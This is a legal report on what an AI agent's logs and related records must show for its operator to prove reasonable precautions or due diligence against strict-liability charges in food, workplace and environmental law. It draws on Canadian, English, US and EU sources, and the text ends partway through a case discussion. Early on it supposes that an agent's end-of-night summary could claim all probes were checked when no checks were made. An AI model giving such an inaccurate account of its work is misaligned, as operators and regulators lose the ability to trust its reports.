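# What an AI agent's records must show for its operator to prove reasonable precautions

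## Strict-liability offences and the defence of reasonable precautions

A strict-liability offence is one that the prosecution can prove from the prohibited act alone, without showing intent or carelessness. Typical cases are selling unsafe food, failing to fence off roadworks and dumping waste without a permit. The accused business can still avoid conviction, but only by proving that it took reasonable care, which lawyers call the due diligence defence. Businesses have usually proved this through testimony from managers and staff, backed by temperature sheets, inspection forms and training files. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools such as sensors, ordering systems and messages. If the operator, the business that uses the agent and would face prosecution, hands the checking to the agent, it has to prove its own care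 largely from records that software made.

Suppose a caterer in England leaves an agent in charge of its cold store overnight. The agent reads the temperature probes, decides which trays of cooked chicken are fit to go out, and releases them to the morning's vans. Some of the chicken is unsafe, customers fall ill, and the local council prosecutes the caterer. The manager can testify about the equipment the business bought and the instructions it gave the agent. But nobody was in the building overnight, so no witness can say whether the agent read the probe on the bottom shelf, what value came back, or what the agent did about it. Most of the evidence on those points will have to come from the log, which is a time-stamped record, made automatically during operation, of what the agent received, did and got back.

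The model at the centre of an agent is a program that takes in text and other data and produces text. It cannot read a thermometer by itself, but it can produce a request in an agreed format, for instance for the current reading of probe 4. Such a request is called a tool call. A separate piece of software, the harness, runs the model and finds the request in its output. The harness passes the request to the probe and returns the answer to the model as new input. The model then produces its next step, which may be another tool call, a message to the manager or an instruction to release a tray. The harness usually logs each request and answer as it goes.

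At the end of the night, the agent may also write a summary stating that all twelve probes were within their limits. The model can write this summary whether or not it made the twelve calls. The entries the harness logged as the readings came in are better evidence that the readings took place, but the operator normally owns the harness too, and entries can be missing from a log without leaving an obvious gap.

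### Three classes of offence

The Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978) gives the clearest explanation of why the accused must prove reasonable precautions. In November 1970 the City of Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, hired Cherokee Disposal and Construction to dispose of all its refuse. Cherokee covered the freshwater springs on a site beside Cannon Creek and piled garbage on top, until the mound sloped steeply to within twenty feet of the water. Pollution resulted, and a court convicted Cherokee under Ontario's water legislation. The City was charged under the same provision, which made it an offence to discharge, or to cause or permit the discharge of, material that might impair water quality. Of the four lower courts that heard the City's case, one acquitted it, one convicted it, one quashed the conviction and one ordered a new trial.

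Judges had tended to assume that either the prosecution had to prove a guilty mind or the act alone was enough, however much care the defendant had taken. Justice Dickson, writing for the whole court, considered the arguments for the harsher rule, which were that businesses take more care when they know no excuse will help them, and that proving fault in every petty case would clog the courts. He replied that there was no evidence that the rule led to more care, and doubted that a business already taking every reasonable precaution would do more if a breach would convict it anyway. On court time, he noted that judges already hear evidence of due diligence at sentencing, so they might as well hear it when deciding guilt.

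The court therefore recognised three classes of offence. For crimes in the ordinary sense, the prosecution must prove a state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. For a strict-liability offence, the prosecution need only prove the act, but the accused can avoid liability by proving that it took all reasonable care or, in a variant of the defence, that it reasonably believed in facts that would have made the act innocent. For an absolute-liability offence, proof of the act is enough for liability. Offences that protect public welfare are strict-liability offences by default. If the statute uses words such as "wilfully" or "knowingly", the prosecution must prove a guilty mind. Liability is absolute only where the legislature has made that clear. Judges decide whether it has from the regulatory scheme, its subject matter, the penalty and the precision of the language. Strantz's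 *Beyond R. v. Sault Ste. Marie* traces how Canadian courts, legislatures and industry took up the strict-liability category.

Whether an offence is classified as strict or absolute liability can determine whether a defendant is convicted. Dickson recounted a 1976 Ontario speeding case, *R. v. Hickey*, in which the driver had relied on a speedometer that a police officer tested at the scene and found to be faulty. One court set the conviction aside because the driver could rely on a reasonable mistake. The Court of Appeal restored it on the same evidence about the speedometer, because it held that speeding was an absolute-liability offence.

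Dickson placed the burden on the accused because normally only the accused knows what it did to avoid the breach, especially when it is a large and complex corporation. The prosecution must prove the prohibited act beyond reasonable doubt, but the accused only has to prove that it took reasonable care on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it more likely than not did so. The City had offered no evidence directed at such a defence, and the court sent the case back for a new trial.

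All of this is Canadian law. In England, reasonable care is a defence to a regulatory charge only where the legislation provides it. English usage of "strict liability" can also differ. Guidance from Nottinghamshire County Council, for example, uses the term for the prohibition alone. According to the guidance, Parliament added the due diligence defence to the food legislation because the prohibition on its own could be unfair.

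### Food

For the defence under section 21 of the *Food Safety Act 1990*, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, the accused must prove that it "took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence" to avoid an offence by itself or by a person under its control. The caterer with the chicken would more likely face a charge under *The Food Safety and Hygiene (England) Regulations 2013*, which cover placing unsafe food on the market. Regulation 12 has the same test in nearly the same words.

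Both laws let a seller that neither prepared nor imported the food prove less than the whole defence. The seller must prove that the offence was due to somebody outside its control, or to information that such a person supplied. It must also prove that it carried out all reasonable checks of the food, or could reasonably rely on its supplier's checks, and that it neither knew nor had reason to suspect that anything was wrong. If the food did not carry the seller's own name or mark, the seller can leave out the checks and prove instead that it did not know, and could not reasonably have been expected to know, that it was committing an offence.

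The route in section 21 of the Food Safety Act 1990 originally extended to section 8, on selling food that failed the safety requirements. Since January 2005 it has covered only sections 14 and 15, on food that is not what the buyer asked for and food with a false description. In England, the 2013 Regulations now provide an equivalent route for unsafe food.

The caterer cooked the chicken itself, so it has to prove the full defence. A shop that bought the trays in and resold them could try the easier route, but if an agent had placed the order, the shop would need a record of which supplier the agent chose and what information or checks the agent relied on. The shop would need that record early, because an accused that blames another person must give the prosecutor written notice, with whatever identifying information it has, at least seven clear days before the hearing and, if it has already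 appeared in court, within a month of the first appearance. After that, it needs the court's permission to rely on blaming another person in its defence.

### Workplace safety

The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which covers Great Britain, differs in putting the limit of reasonableness in the duty itself. Many of its duties are to do something "so far as is reasonably practicable", and under section 40 the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. An agent's log may be strong evidence of what the business did on the day, but it will seldom show why a further guard, a slower conveyor or a second person checking was not reasonably practicable, since a manager will usually have decided that months earlier.

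In February 1975 a Member of Parliament asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution, and it declined. The minister Harold Walker said in a written answer (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W*) that defendants would already have considered what means were practicable as part of their statutory duty. If Walker was right, the material for the defence should exist before any accident, and an operator that first works out its reasons after receiving a summons is in a weak position.

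Ontario's Occupational Health and Safety Act requires employers to "take every precaution reasonable in the circumstances" to protect workers. The trade magazine Manufacturing AUTOMATION reads this as, in effect, a duty to act with due diligence. An employer charged with failing to ensure that the measures in the safety regulations were in place has a defence under the Act if it took every precaution reasonable in the circumstances. In the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *R. v. Greater Sudbury (City)* (2023), the city had hired a contractor to repair a water main and sent its own inspectors only to check quality. One of the contractor's workers struck and killed a pedestrian while reversing a road grader through an intersection. The regulations required a fence and a signaller, and the site had neither.

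The eight judges split evenly, which left in place a ruling that the City was an employer and had breached its duty, with its due diligence still to be decided. Justice Martin, writing for four of them, held that the prosecution did not have to prove that the City controlled the site or the workers. Control becomes relevant when the employer tries to prove due diligence. Justices Rowe and O'Bonsawin objected in dissent that this reverses the structure of an offence, because every employer on a project is in breach as soon as anyone neglects any measure and must then establish its own defence. The objection has force on a crowded building site. But under the ruling that stands, an Ontario operator has to bring evidence of how little control it had over a hazard and how it used that control.

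### Environment

Section 33 of the *Environmental Protection Act 1990* makes it an offence in England and Wales to deposit controlled waste without a permit or in breach of its terms. The defence in subsection (7) uses the same words as the food legislation, "all reasonable precautions" and "all due diligence". Subsection (5) matters to a haulier that lets an agent dispatch its lorries, because it treats a person who controls a vehicle, or is in a position to control it, as knowingly causing any deposit of waste from it, whether or not they gave instructions. The haulier would therefore gain little by replying only that the agent picked the destination, and would have to prove its precautions.

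Canada's Fisheries Act covers pollution of fish habitat as well as fishing. Under section 78.6, a person cannot be convicted if they establish that they "exercised all due diligence" to prevent the offence, or that they made a reasonable and honest mistake of fact. A Nova Scotia court set out both defences in a case about a company that ended up with fish handled in breach of the regulations.

The operator of a sewage works in England commits an offence under *The Environmental Permitting (England and Wales) Regulations 2016* if it breaks a condition of its environmental permit, and the defences in regulation 40, as it stood in December 2017, do not include due diligence. One provision concerns water from abandoned mines. The other protects an accused who acted in an emergency to avoid danger to human health, took all reasonably practicable steps to minimise the pollution, and gave the regulator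 particulars as soon as reasonably practicable. If an agent doses the tanks with great care and the discharge still breaches the permit, a complete log of its work would not be a defence, although evidence of care may still affect the penalty. In an emergency the log would matter a great deal, because the defence depends on what the operator did and how soon it told the regulator.

The table below sets out who has to prove what. Wherever the accused carries the burden, the standard is the balance of probabilities.

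| Offence | Prosecution must prove | Accused must prove | Is reasonable care a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing unsafe food on the market (England) | The food was unsafe and the accused placed it on the market | All reasonable precautions and all due diligence, or the facts of the easier route | Yes |
| Breach of a "reasonably practicable" safety duty (Great Britain) | The duty applied and the accused did not achieve what it required | It was not reasonably practicable to do more | Yes, as part of the duty |
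| Missing safety measures at a workplace (Ontario) | The accused was an employer and the measures were not in place | Every precaution reasonable in the circumstances | Yes |
| Depositing waste without a permit (England and Wales) | The deposit, and the lack of a permit covering it | All reasonable precautions and all due diligence | Yes |
| Fisheries Act offences (Canada) | The prohibited act | All due diligence, or a reasonable and honest mistake of fact | Yes |
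| Breach of an environmental permit condition (England and Wales) | The breach | An emergency, with steps to limit pollution and prompt notice to the regulator | No |

### Setting up precautions and keeping them working

"All reasonable precautions" and "all due diligence" are separate requirements, and the accused must prove both. Taking precautions means setting up arrangements that should prevent the offence, and exercising diligence means making sure they keep working. The Supreme Court of Canada made much the same distinction in *Sault Ste. Marie* when it said that an employer must establish "a proper system to prevent commission of the offence" and take reasonable steps to ensure that it operates effectively.

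For the caterer, the precautions would include the choice and placing of the probes, the temperature limits, the instructions to the agent, any trials before the business trusted it with the cold store, and the name of the person it should wake if a reading was too high. Most of the evidence of these precautions predates the night in question and sits outside the log, in purchase records, test results and saved versions of the instructions. Diligence concerns what happened after the business put these precautions in place, including whether the probes stayed accurate, whether anyone checked the agent's work from week to week, and whether anyone tested it again after the supplier replaced the model. An excellent written plan or a year of good readings proves only half of the defence on its own. The business must show that people followed the plan, and explain why it chose those temperature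 limits and thought the agent fit for the job.

The diligence must also be the accused's own. Dickson wrote that a company's defence depends on the care taken by its "directing mind and will", meaning the people senior enough for the law to treat their acts as the company's. So even if a log shows that the agent did everything right, the caterer must also show what its managers did to set up and supervise the agent, whatever legal status a court might give it.

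### Why a gap in the records hurts the accused

Uncertainty usually helps the defendant in a criminal trial, but it helps the prosecution when the defendant has to prove due diligence. Suppose the caterer's log stops at ten past one and resumes just before five. The agent may have read every probe in between and the harness failed to write the entries, or the agent may have read none of them. The prosecution doesn't need to find out which, because laboratory results and a delivery note may be enough to prove that the caterer sold unsafe chicken. The caterer has to persuade the court that the checks probably took place, and it has not done so if the court cannot tell either way. In *R v. Pisces Fishery Incorporated*, a Canadian court set aside an acquittal partly because the evidence did not show that the company had any formal system for complying with the law.

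None of these defences requires a log as such, and other evidence can fill a gap, but this is easier with human staff. A cook who forgot to fill in the temperature sheet can still testify that the fridge was cold at three o'clock, and the court may believe the cook. An agent cannot give comparable evidence. If someone asked the model the next day what it did, it would generate a new answer from whatever records it was given, and that answer would be no more reliable than those records.

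The agent also somewhat weakens Dickson's reason for placing the burden on the accused, which was that the accused generally has the means of proof. An operator has them only if it kept the log. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company may hold part of the record, and the operator may not learn how long the company keeps it until asking for a copy.

It is uncertain whether any court has yet decided a due diligence defence on an AI agent's records. *Sault Ste. Marie* concerned a landfill contractor, and *Greater Sudbury* concerned a road grader with a human driver. Many strict-liability prosecutions end in magistrates' courts or their Canadian equivalents, which often publish no reasons, so a ruling could exist without being widely known.

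## What statutes, permits and technical standards require a record to contain

Until courts rule on AI agents' records, the law on ordinary operating records is the best guide to what an agent's log should contain. Regulators have specified what those records must contain for decades, and some American environmental rules require an operator to produce them as part of its defence.

### The upset defence for water discharges

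In the United States, a plant that discharges wastewater into a river needs a permit under the Clean Water Act, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces. Under EPA's *Standard Permit Conditions* (2024), any departure from the permit is a violation. Criminal penalties require at least negligence, but a company can owe civil penalties however careful it was. The upset defence and similar American air-pollution defences therefore apply mainly to claims for civil penalties. They are useful to operators elsewhere because they set out what the records must prove.

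The first regulations under the Clean Water Act made no allowance for events outside a plant's control. In 1977 a federal appeals court held in *Marathon Oil* that the Act sometimes requires such an allowance, as a later opinion published by Justia recounts. An upset is an exceptional incident in which a plant unintentionally and temporarily breaches a technology-based limit because of factors beyond its reasonable control. Regulators derive these limits from what treatment equipment can achieve. The upset defence does not cover limits set to protect a particular river.

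A company that relies on the defence must prove it "through properly signed, contemporaneous operating logs, or other relevant evidence". Contemporaneous means made at the time of the event. The company must identify the cause of the upset and show that it was operating the plant properly at the time. It must also have notified the regulator within 24 hours and carried out any remedial measures the permit required. EPA's *Standard Conditions of NPDES Permits* (2015), a training course, teaches the same elements for federal discharge permits in general. Factories that discharge into a public treatment works have a similar defence, in a regulation that FindLaw reproduces. They bear the burden of proof and must show that they ran the plant in a "prudent and workman-like manner" and followed the applicable operating and maintenance procedures.

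Suppose an agent controls the treatment tanks at a metal-finishing factory and a dosing pump fails. A good log would show the agent's commands to the pump, the pump's failure to respond, the acidity readings before and after, and when the agent closed the outlet. Together with the pump's maintenance history, the log could prove what went wrong and that the plant was properly operated.

If the agent had ordered the wrong dose, the same log would probably defeat the upset defence, which doesn't cover breaches caused by operational error or by careless or improper operation. The defence is narrower than due diligence in England or Canada, where a business with a sound system can sometimes escape conviction despite a mistake by someone in it. An American operator needs a log detailed enough to rule out its own agent as the cause.

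EPA's permit conditions also list what every monitoring record must contain:

- the date, exact place and time of the sample or measurement
- the individuals who took it
- the dates of any analyses, and the individuals who performed them
- the analytical techniques or methods
- the results

The company must also keep its calibration and maintenance records and the original strip charts, which are the traces drawn by instruments that measure continuously. The nearest equivalent in an agent-run plant is the raw stream of sensor readings, so an operator that kept only the agent's hourly averages would be discarding the sort of record the permit requires.

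### The nine-part defence for air-pollution malfunctions

EPA once offered a more demanding defence to factories and power stations that broke an air-emission standard because equipment failed. The version for nitric acid plants is *Affirmative defense for violations of emission standards during malfunction* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. It protects a company only against civil penalties, so a court can still order the plant to stop or change what it is doing. The company must prove all nine parts of the defence on the balance of probabilities. The table pairs each part with the records that would help most if an agent ran the plant.

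| What the company must prove | Records likely to matter most |
|---|---|
| A sudden, infrequent and unavoidable failure caused the violation. Better planning, design or maintenance could not have prevented it, and it was not part of a recurring pattern | Design files, maintenance history and logs of earlier faults |
| Repairs were as fast as possible, with overtime and off-shift labour where practicable | Work orders and staff rotas |
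| The company kept the frequency, amount and duration of the violation to a minimum | Emission readings and the agent's commands |
| Any bypass of equipment was unavoidable to prevent death, injury or severe property damage | The log of the decision, with the readings behind it |
| The company took all possible steps to limit harm to air quality, the environment and health | The agent's commands and its messages to staff |
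| Monitoring and control systems stayed on if at all possible | The instruments' own records of when they were running |
| Signed, contemporaneous operating logs documented all the actions taken in response | The log itself |
| The plant followed good practice for minimising emissions at all times | Procedures, and logs from ordinary days |
| The company prepared a written root-cause analysis | A report written afterwards from all of these |

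The malfunction defence requires signed logs and accepts no alternative, whereas a company relying on the upset defence can fill a gap in its logs with "other relevant evidence", such as a witness. On a plain reading of the malfunction defence, a company that did not document its response to the breakdown loses the case, even if everybody accepts that the response was excellent.

The root-cause analysis is the only record in the list that has to be made after the event. Its purpose is to determine, correct and eliminate the primary causes of the malfunction, and it must also estimate the resulting emissions, using the best monitoring methods and engineering judgment. If an agent's decision contributed to the event, the engineers would need to know which version of the model was running, what instructions it had, and exactly what data it received. A record of the agent's actions alone would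 give them little to analyse, and they could not rely on running the agent again, since a model can produce different output from the same input.

The company must also send the regulator a written report with supporting documents, normally alongside its next periodic compliance report. The stricter version for power stations required a telephone call or fax within two business days and the full report within 45 days.

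### Which of these defences survive

The upset defence for water remains in force. The defences for air pollution have had a more complicated history because of a dispute over whether EPA may decide in advance when a court can impose a penalty.

In 2008 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck down an exemption for emissions during start-up, shutdown and malfunction, holding that emission standards must apply continuously. EPA responded from 2010 by adding the malfunction defence to individual air standards, beginning with cement plants. In 2014 the same court struck down the cement version in *NRDC v. EPA* because Congress had given courts the power over penalties in private lawsuits. EPA has been removing the defence from its rules since then.

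EPA has not finished removing the defence. *Redline/Strikeout for proposed amendments to remove remaining affirmative defense provisions* (Bergin, 2024), an EPA memorandum, listed 18 sets of rules that still contained the defence or wording left over from it, covering pulp mills, pharmaceutical plants, lead smelters and other industries. According to the Federal Register notice *Removal of Affirmative Defense Provisions from Specified New Source Performance Standards*, EPA removed it from only one of these on 2 September 2025, the rule for about 23 plants that make polyether polyols, a group of industrial chemicals. A court-approved settlement had set a deadline for that rule alone, and EPA left the other 17 for later. The nitric acid version was still in the regulations on 13 August 2026. A company could cite it, but its opponent would have a strong reply in the 2014 ruling.

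A separate emergency defence, dating from 1992, applies to the operating permits that large sources of air pollution must hold. EPA abolished it in 2023, explaining in the Federal Register (2023) that the defence conflicted with the courts' authority over penalties. Trade groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for them on 5 September 2025. According to ELR's case summary, *SSM Litigation Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), the central reason was that the emergency defence is a complete defence to liability, so it does not limit the remedies a court can order once it has found a violation. EPA restored the old text on 1 June 2026 through the Federal Register's *Rescission of Title V Emergency Affirmative Defense Rule* (2026).

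The restored defence also calls for signed, contemporaneous logs or other relevant evidence. The company must identify the cause of the emergency and prove that it was operating the plant properly and took all reasonable steps to minimise the excess emissions. It must also have notified the permitting authority within two working days. The defence excludes operator error and poor maintenance and covers only technology-based limits, so it is narrower than EPA's press release (EPA (2026)) suggests. The release described the change as protection for good-faith operators against sudden, unavoidable events. States have never had to include the defence in their permit programmes, so a plant should check its own permit before relying on it.

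### Food records

Food law in Europe and the United States is based on HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). A business identifies the hazards in its process, finds the steps where it can control them, sets limits for those steps, monitors them, and decides in advance what to do if a reading falls outside the limits. Article 5 of EU Regulation 852/2004, which Great Britain kept after leaving the EU, requires most food businesses to have procedures based on HACCP. They must also keep enough paperwork, given how large the business is and what it does, to show that the controls are working. The article does not list the fields a record must contain, so each business decides what to record when it checks a fridge.

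American law is much more specific. The eCFR's *Requirements Applying to Records That Must Be Established and Maintained* requires most food factories to record the actual values and observations obtained during monitoring, so a tick to show that the temperature was acceptable would not be enough. Staff must create the record "concurrently with performance of the activity documented", and it must be accurate, indelible and legible. It must identify the plant, the date and, where appropriate, the time and the product lot. The person who performed the activity must sign or initial it.

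The HACCP regulation for meat and poultry plants in the eCFR also requires records to contain actual values. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which inspects these plants, trains its staff with the slides in *Recordkeeping* (2020). They include a quiz about an employee who performs a check and moves on to other duties without writing down the result. The regulation requires each entry to be made when the event occurs, so the plant has a records problem even if the check was done correctly. An AI agent that ran checks all night and recorded them only in the morning would create the same problem.

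Agents also fit some of these rules quite well. FSIS's *Commonly Asked Questions from Small and Very Small Plants Regarding HACCP*, last updated in 2008, accepts computer records as long as the plant ensures that nobody can alter them. It also lets a single monitoring event include several measurements. The entry needs every value, but only one time and one signature or set of initials. By that reasoning, an agent that reads twelve cold-store probes in one round makes one entry with twelve values.

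The eCFR's monitoring and verification rules for American food factories also require a "preventive controls qualified individual", someone with suitable training or job experience, to review monitoring and corrective-action records or oversee their review. The deadline is normally seven working days, and a longer one needs a written justification. The reviewer checks that the records are complete, that the work followed the food safety plan and that staff made appropriate decisions when something went wrong.

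If the review finds that the records are incomplete, the business must respond much as it would to a failed control, by correcting the problem, assessing the safety of all the affected food and, if necessary, keeping that food off the market. This rule does not apply to the caterer from the previous section, whose log stops at ten past one and resumes before five, because the caterer is in England. An American factory with the same gap would have to evaluate the food that was in the store during those hours, and would do so within days, when it could still test or recall the food. If a business may later have to prove its care, a prompt written assessment of a gap is far more useful than an explanation offered at trial.

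### Recording everything or only the exceptions

Many small British caterers use *Safer Food, Better Business*, a free pack from the Food Standards Agency that contains a diary. The person in charge signs it each day to confirm that staff made the opening and closing checks and followed the pack's safe methods. The rest of the diary is mainly for recording what went wrong and what staff did about it, so the page for a day without problems can contain little more than a signature.

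Other regulators accept the same approach for some checks. The Finnish Food Authority's *Setting Up a Restaurant* says that a restaurant inspecting its cleanliness every day can usually record only the surfaces it found dirty and the fact that staff rewashed them, but it tells restaurants to record storage temperatures regularly. By contrast, the eCFR lets American factories keep either affirmative refrigeration records, which show that the temperature stayed under control, or exception records, which show when it did not.

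The main reason to record only exceptions is to save people's time and attention. A cook who must write down forty normal temperatures a day may start to fill in the sheet without looking at the thermometer, and an inspector reading forty normal entries may miss an abnormal one among them. A short list of problems and responses is easier to keep honestly and much easier to read. It is also good evidence that the business notices and deals with faults.

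Exception records make it hard for a business to prove its precautions, because an empty page can mean either that nothing went wrong or that nobody looked. The British diary deals with this by requiring a daily signature from somebody who was there and can testify about the day. The Finnish guide says that records may help a restaurant show it acted correctly when a customer reports food poisoning. A series of recorded temperatures is better evidence of that than a blank page.

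The case for recording every reading is stronger when an agent does the monitoring. Software can store each reading at almost no cost, without the boredom that can make people skip entries, and nobody is present to sign for an uneventful night. If the agent logs only alarms, an empty file could mean that a probe failed, the program crashed or nothing went wrong. An operator that prefers exception records should at least log a regular signal that the monitoring was running, and keep it with the probes' calibration results.

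When an agent keeps the records, the work shifts from writing them to reading them. An agent that reads twelve probes every five minutes produces 1,440 values in a ten-hour night, too many for a manager to review each morning. A sensible arrangement is to log every value and generate a short list of exceptions from the log for a person to review. The full log remains available to check whether the list left anything out. The log may also have gaps, a problem that experiments on agents' logs address.

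### Who signs when an agent makes the check

The American rules are worded for checks made by human beings. A water-permit record must name "the individual(s) who performed the sampling or measurements". A meat-plant entry must have the signature or initials of "the establishment employee making the entry", and a food-factory record must have the signature or initials of "the person performing the activity". An agent is neither an individual nor an employee. A company might argue that it is the "person" performing the activity, because American food law defines that word to include corporations, but the requirement for a signature or initials suggests that the word refers to a human being here.

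If the morning manager initials the overnight readings on a form that presents the initials as those of whoever took the readings, the record is untrue. This harms the operator because it misleads the regulator and makes it easy for the prosecution to cross-examine the manager, who was asleep at the time. Under the Clean Water Act, a knowingly false statement in a required record can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or six months in prison, or both.

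The certificate that EPA's permit conditions require with a company's reports is a better model. A senior officer, or someone that officer has authorised in writing, signs it. The certificate states that staff prepared the document under the signatory's direction or supervision, using a system designed to ensure that "qualified personnel properly gathered and evaluated the information". It also states that the signatory has asked the people who manage the system or gathered the data and that, to the best of the signatory's knowledge, the information is true, accurate and complete.

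Much of that would work for an agent. A named manager can honestly certify who set up the system, what it was designed to do, and what inquiries the manager made before signing. The problem is the words "qualified personnel", because no personnel gathered the overnight readings. Until regulators revise the wording, an operator would be wise to ask its regulator how to complete the form and to keep the answer.

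It is safer for the log to identify separately what made the check and who reviewed it. The entry for three o'clock would identify the agent, its software version and the probe. The entry for half past seven would give the manager's name, the time of the review, and what the manager looked at and decided. A cryptographic signature, which is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, may help to show which system wrote an entry and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show that a responsible person read the entry, which is much of the reason for asking for initials. Whether a court will admit such an entry is a separate question of evidence law.

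### Logging rules written for AI

The logging duty in the European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies only to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the product after sale, and to the user's monitoring of its operation. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs that are under its control. Article 26(6) places a matching duty on the deployer, the Act's term for the business that uses the system (the operator in this report).

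Article 12 specifies a log's contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For any other high-risk system, it prescribes no particular fields, so a log could comply and still lack the temperature that a court wants to know.

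Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation.

Many of the agents discussed here will fall outside these duties. Annex III does not mention food preparation, so an agent that checks a restaurant's fridges in Lyon is unlikely to be high-risk under it. The annex covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so an agent that protects a drinking-water network could qualify. The operator of a sewage works could argue that its agent does not, because the works treats waste water and does not supply water. A worksite agent might qualify if it monitors and evaluates workers' performance or acts as a safety component of certain machinery.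 The Act applies to businesses outside the EU only in limited cases, such as when they use the system's output in the EU, so it generally does not cover the caterer in England.

Technical standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. The two most important drafts are ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a European standard for this purpose, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. That presumption would not apply in a food or pollution prosecution, but compliance with a recognised standard would be useful evidence of reasonable precautions.

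*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, sets a minimum for audit records. They should identify the agent, the user or system it acted for, the tool or resource it used, the action it requested and whether that action was authorised. They should also include a time and an identifier that links related entries. These records would suit a dispute over whether an agent had permission to order from a particular supplier. They would fall short for a cold store because the minimum omits the probe's reading and the limit that applied, so an operator would have to add the contents of a HACCP record.

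Singapore's government published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can reach, give agents identities that staff can trace, decide which actions need a person's approval, and monitor agents in use. An operator that followed it would generate much of the evidence of precautions that a log of one night's work cannot provide, including the reasons for the agent's limits and the name of the person who approved them.

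### How long to keep the records

The AI Act's minimum retention period is six months for both providers and deployers, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. A prosecutor may have much longer than that to bring a case. Under section 34 of the Food Safety Act 1990, a prosecution must begin within three years of the offence or one year of its discovery by the prosecutor, whichever is earlier. The same limits apply under the English food hygiene regulations of 2013.

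Suppose the caterer sells the unsafe chicken on 1 March 2027 and the council discovers the offence on 15 March. The council has until about mid-March 2028 to begin a prosecution. If the caterer kept logs for only the AI Act's six months, it could delete the log at the beginning of September 2027, half a year before the deadline. If the council discovered the offence only in 2029, it could still prosecute until 1 March 2030.

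| Records | Minimum retention | Time limit for proceedings |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of high-risk AI systems (EU) | Six months | Depends on national law and the offence |
| HACCP records (England) | An "appropriate period" | Three years from the offence or one year from discovery, whichever is earlier |
| Restaurant own-check records (Finland) | One year from processing the food, or from its date of minimum durability | Depends on the offence |
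| Food-factory records (United States) | Two years | Generally five years for federal crimes |
| Water-permit monitoring records (United States) | Three years, which EPA can extend | Generally five years for civil penalties |

In the English and American rows, a business can comply with the retention rule and still have no records left when it needs to defend itself. Retention rules exist mainly so that inspectors can see recent records. An operator that wants records for its defence should keep them for the time limit for proceedings plus some months, since a summons may arrive well after the prosecutor has begun the case. In England the offence of depositing waste without a permit has no fixed time limit, so a haulier has to choose a retention period and be able to justify it.

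A business needs to keep records about the agent itself for longer than the nightly log. The American food rules require a factory to keep records on the general adequacy of its equipment and processes for two years after it stops using that equipment or those processes. The results of the trials a business relied on when it decided to trust an agent with its cold store arguably belong in that category. If the agent worked there for four years, the business would need to keep those results for at least six.

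If a log identifies staff or customers, however, European and British data protection law forbids keeping that personal data for longer than necessary. The operator can legitimately keep a log for the limitation period in case it has to defend a prosecution, but it should write that reason down and remove names that serve no purpose. It should also check its contract with the company that hosts the model. If that company deletes its copies after 30 days, the operator has 30 days to obtain anything its own harness did not save.

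## What courts have accepted and rejected as proof of precautions

A business can keep every record its regulator requires and still lose, because a court also considers whether the precautions behind the records were good enough. The decided cases concern human inspectors, laboratories and ordinary equipment, so we can only infer how they apply to an AI agent. Most of the detailed judgments are Canadian, but the English ones deal more closely with how much checking a business must do.

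### The factors courts weigh

Canadian judges often work from a list of fourteen factors that an Ontario court compiled in 1992 in *R. v. Commander Business Furniture*. They fall into five rough groups:

- the harm: its nature and gravity, whether the accused could have foreseen it, and the character of the neighbourhood
- the response: what the accused did about the problem, over what period and how promptly
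- the system: the preventive measures in place and the alternatives available
- outside standards: compliance with legislation, industry practice, the skill expected of the accused and the actions of officials
- constraints: complexity, cost, and matters beyond the accused's control, including the limits of technology

An agent's log is good evidence of the response and of whether the system was running. Evidence on most of the other factors will be in managers' earlier documents.

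In *R. v. Gonder*, a 1981 Yukon case, the judge said that the best way to measure care is often to compare what the accused did with what it could have done. The accused had to prove that it had no reasonable and feasible alternative that might have avoided or reduced the harm. An operator therefore needs evidence about the precautions it decided not to take.

*R. v. Bata Industries*, another Ontario case from 1992, concerned liquid industrial waste that escaped into the ground. Prosecutors charged the company and three of its directors. The company failed to prove that it had a proper system or had taken reasonable steps to make the system work. For the directors, the judge asked whether the board had set up a pollution-prevention system with supervision and inspection, and whether each director had made sure that officers would report on the system periodically and report serious breaches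 promptly. Directors could reasonably rely on those reports but had to review them. They also had to react "immediately and personally" on learning that the system had failed. The court acquitted the chairman, Thomas Bata, and convicted the other two.

The *Bata* questions are about the people who oversee the system. If an agent emails a weekly compliance report to a director, the email proves only that the report was sent. The director's defence depends on having read it and responded, so the operator needs a record of that too. The judge allowed directors to rely on reports from officers, consultants, lawyers "or other informed parties". Whether software could be an informed party is an open question, so a director would be safer relying on a report that a named manager had checked.

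### Checks that missed the hazard

In *R. v. Imperial Oil* (2000), the British Columbia Court of Appeal did not accept a refinery's frequent testing as sufficient proof of reasonable precautions. The refinery's waste water had failed a toxicity test. The company used a petrol additive called MMT, which later research found to be harmful to fish. *The Decline and Fall of the Due Diligence Defence* (Keen, Manhas and Bouhid, 2024) recounts that Imperial Oil tested its waste water more often than its permit required and had a programme for assessing environmental risks. At the time, neither the supplier's safety sheet nor any published research warned of harm to fish.

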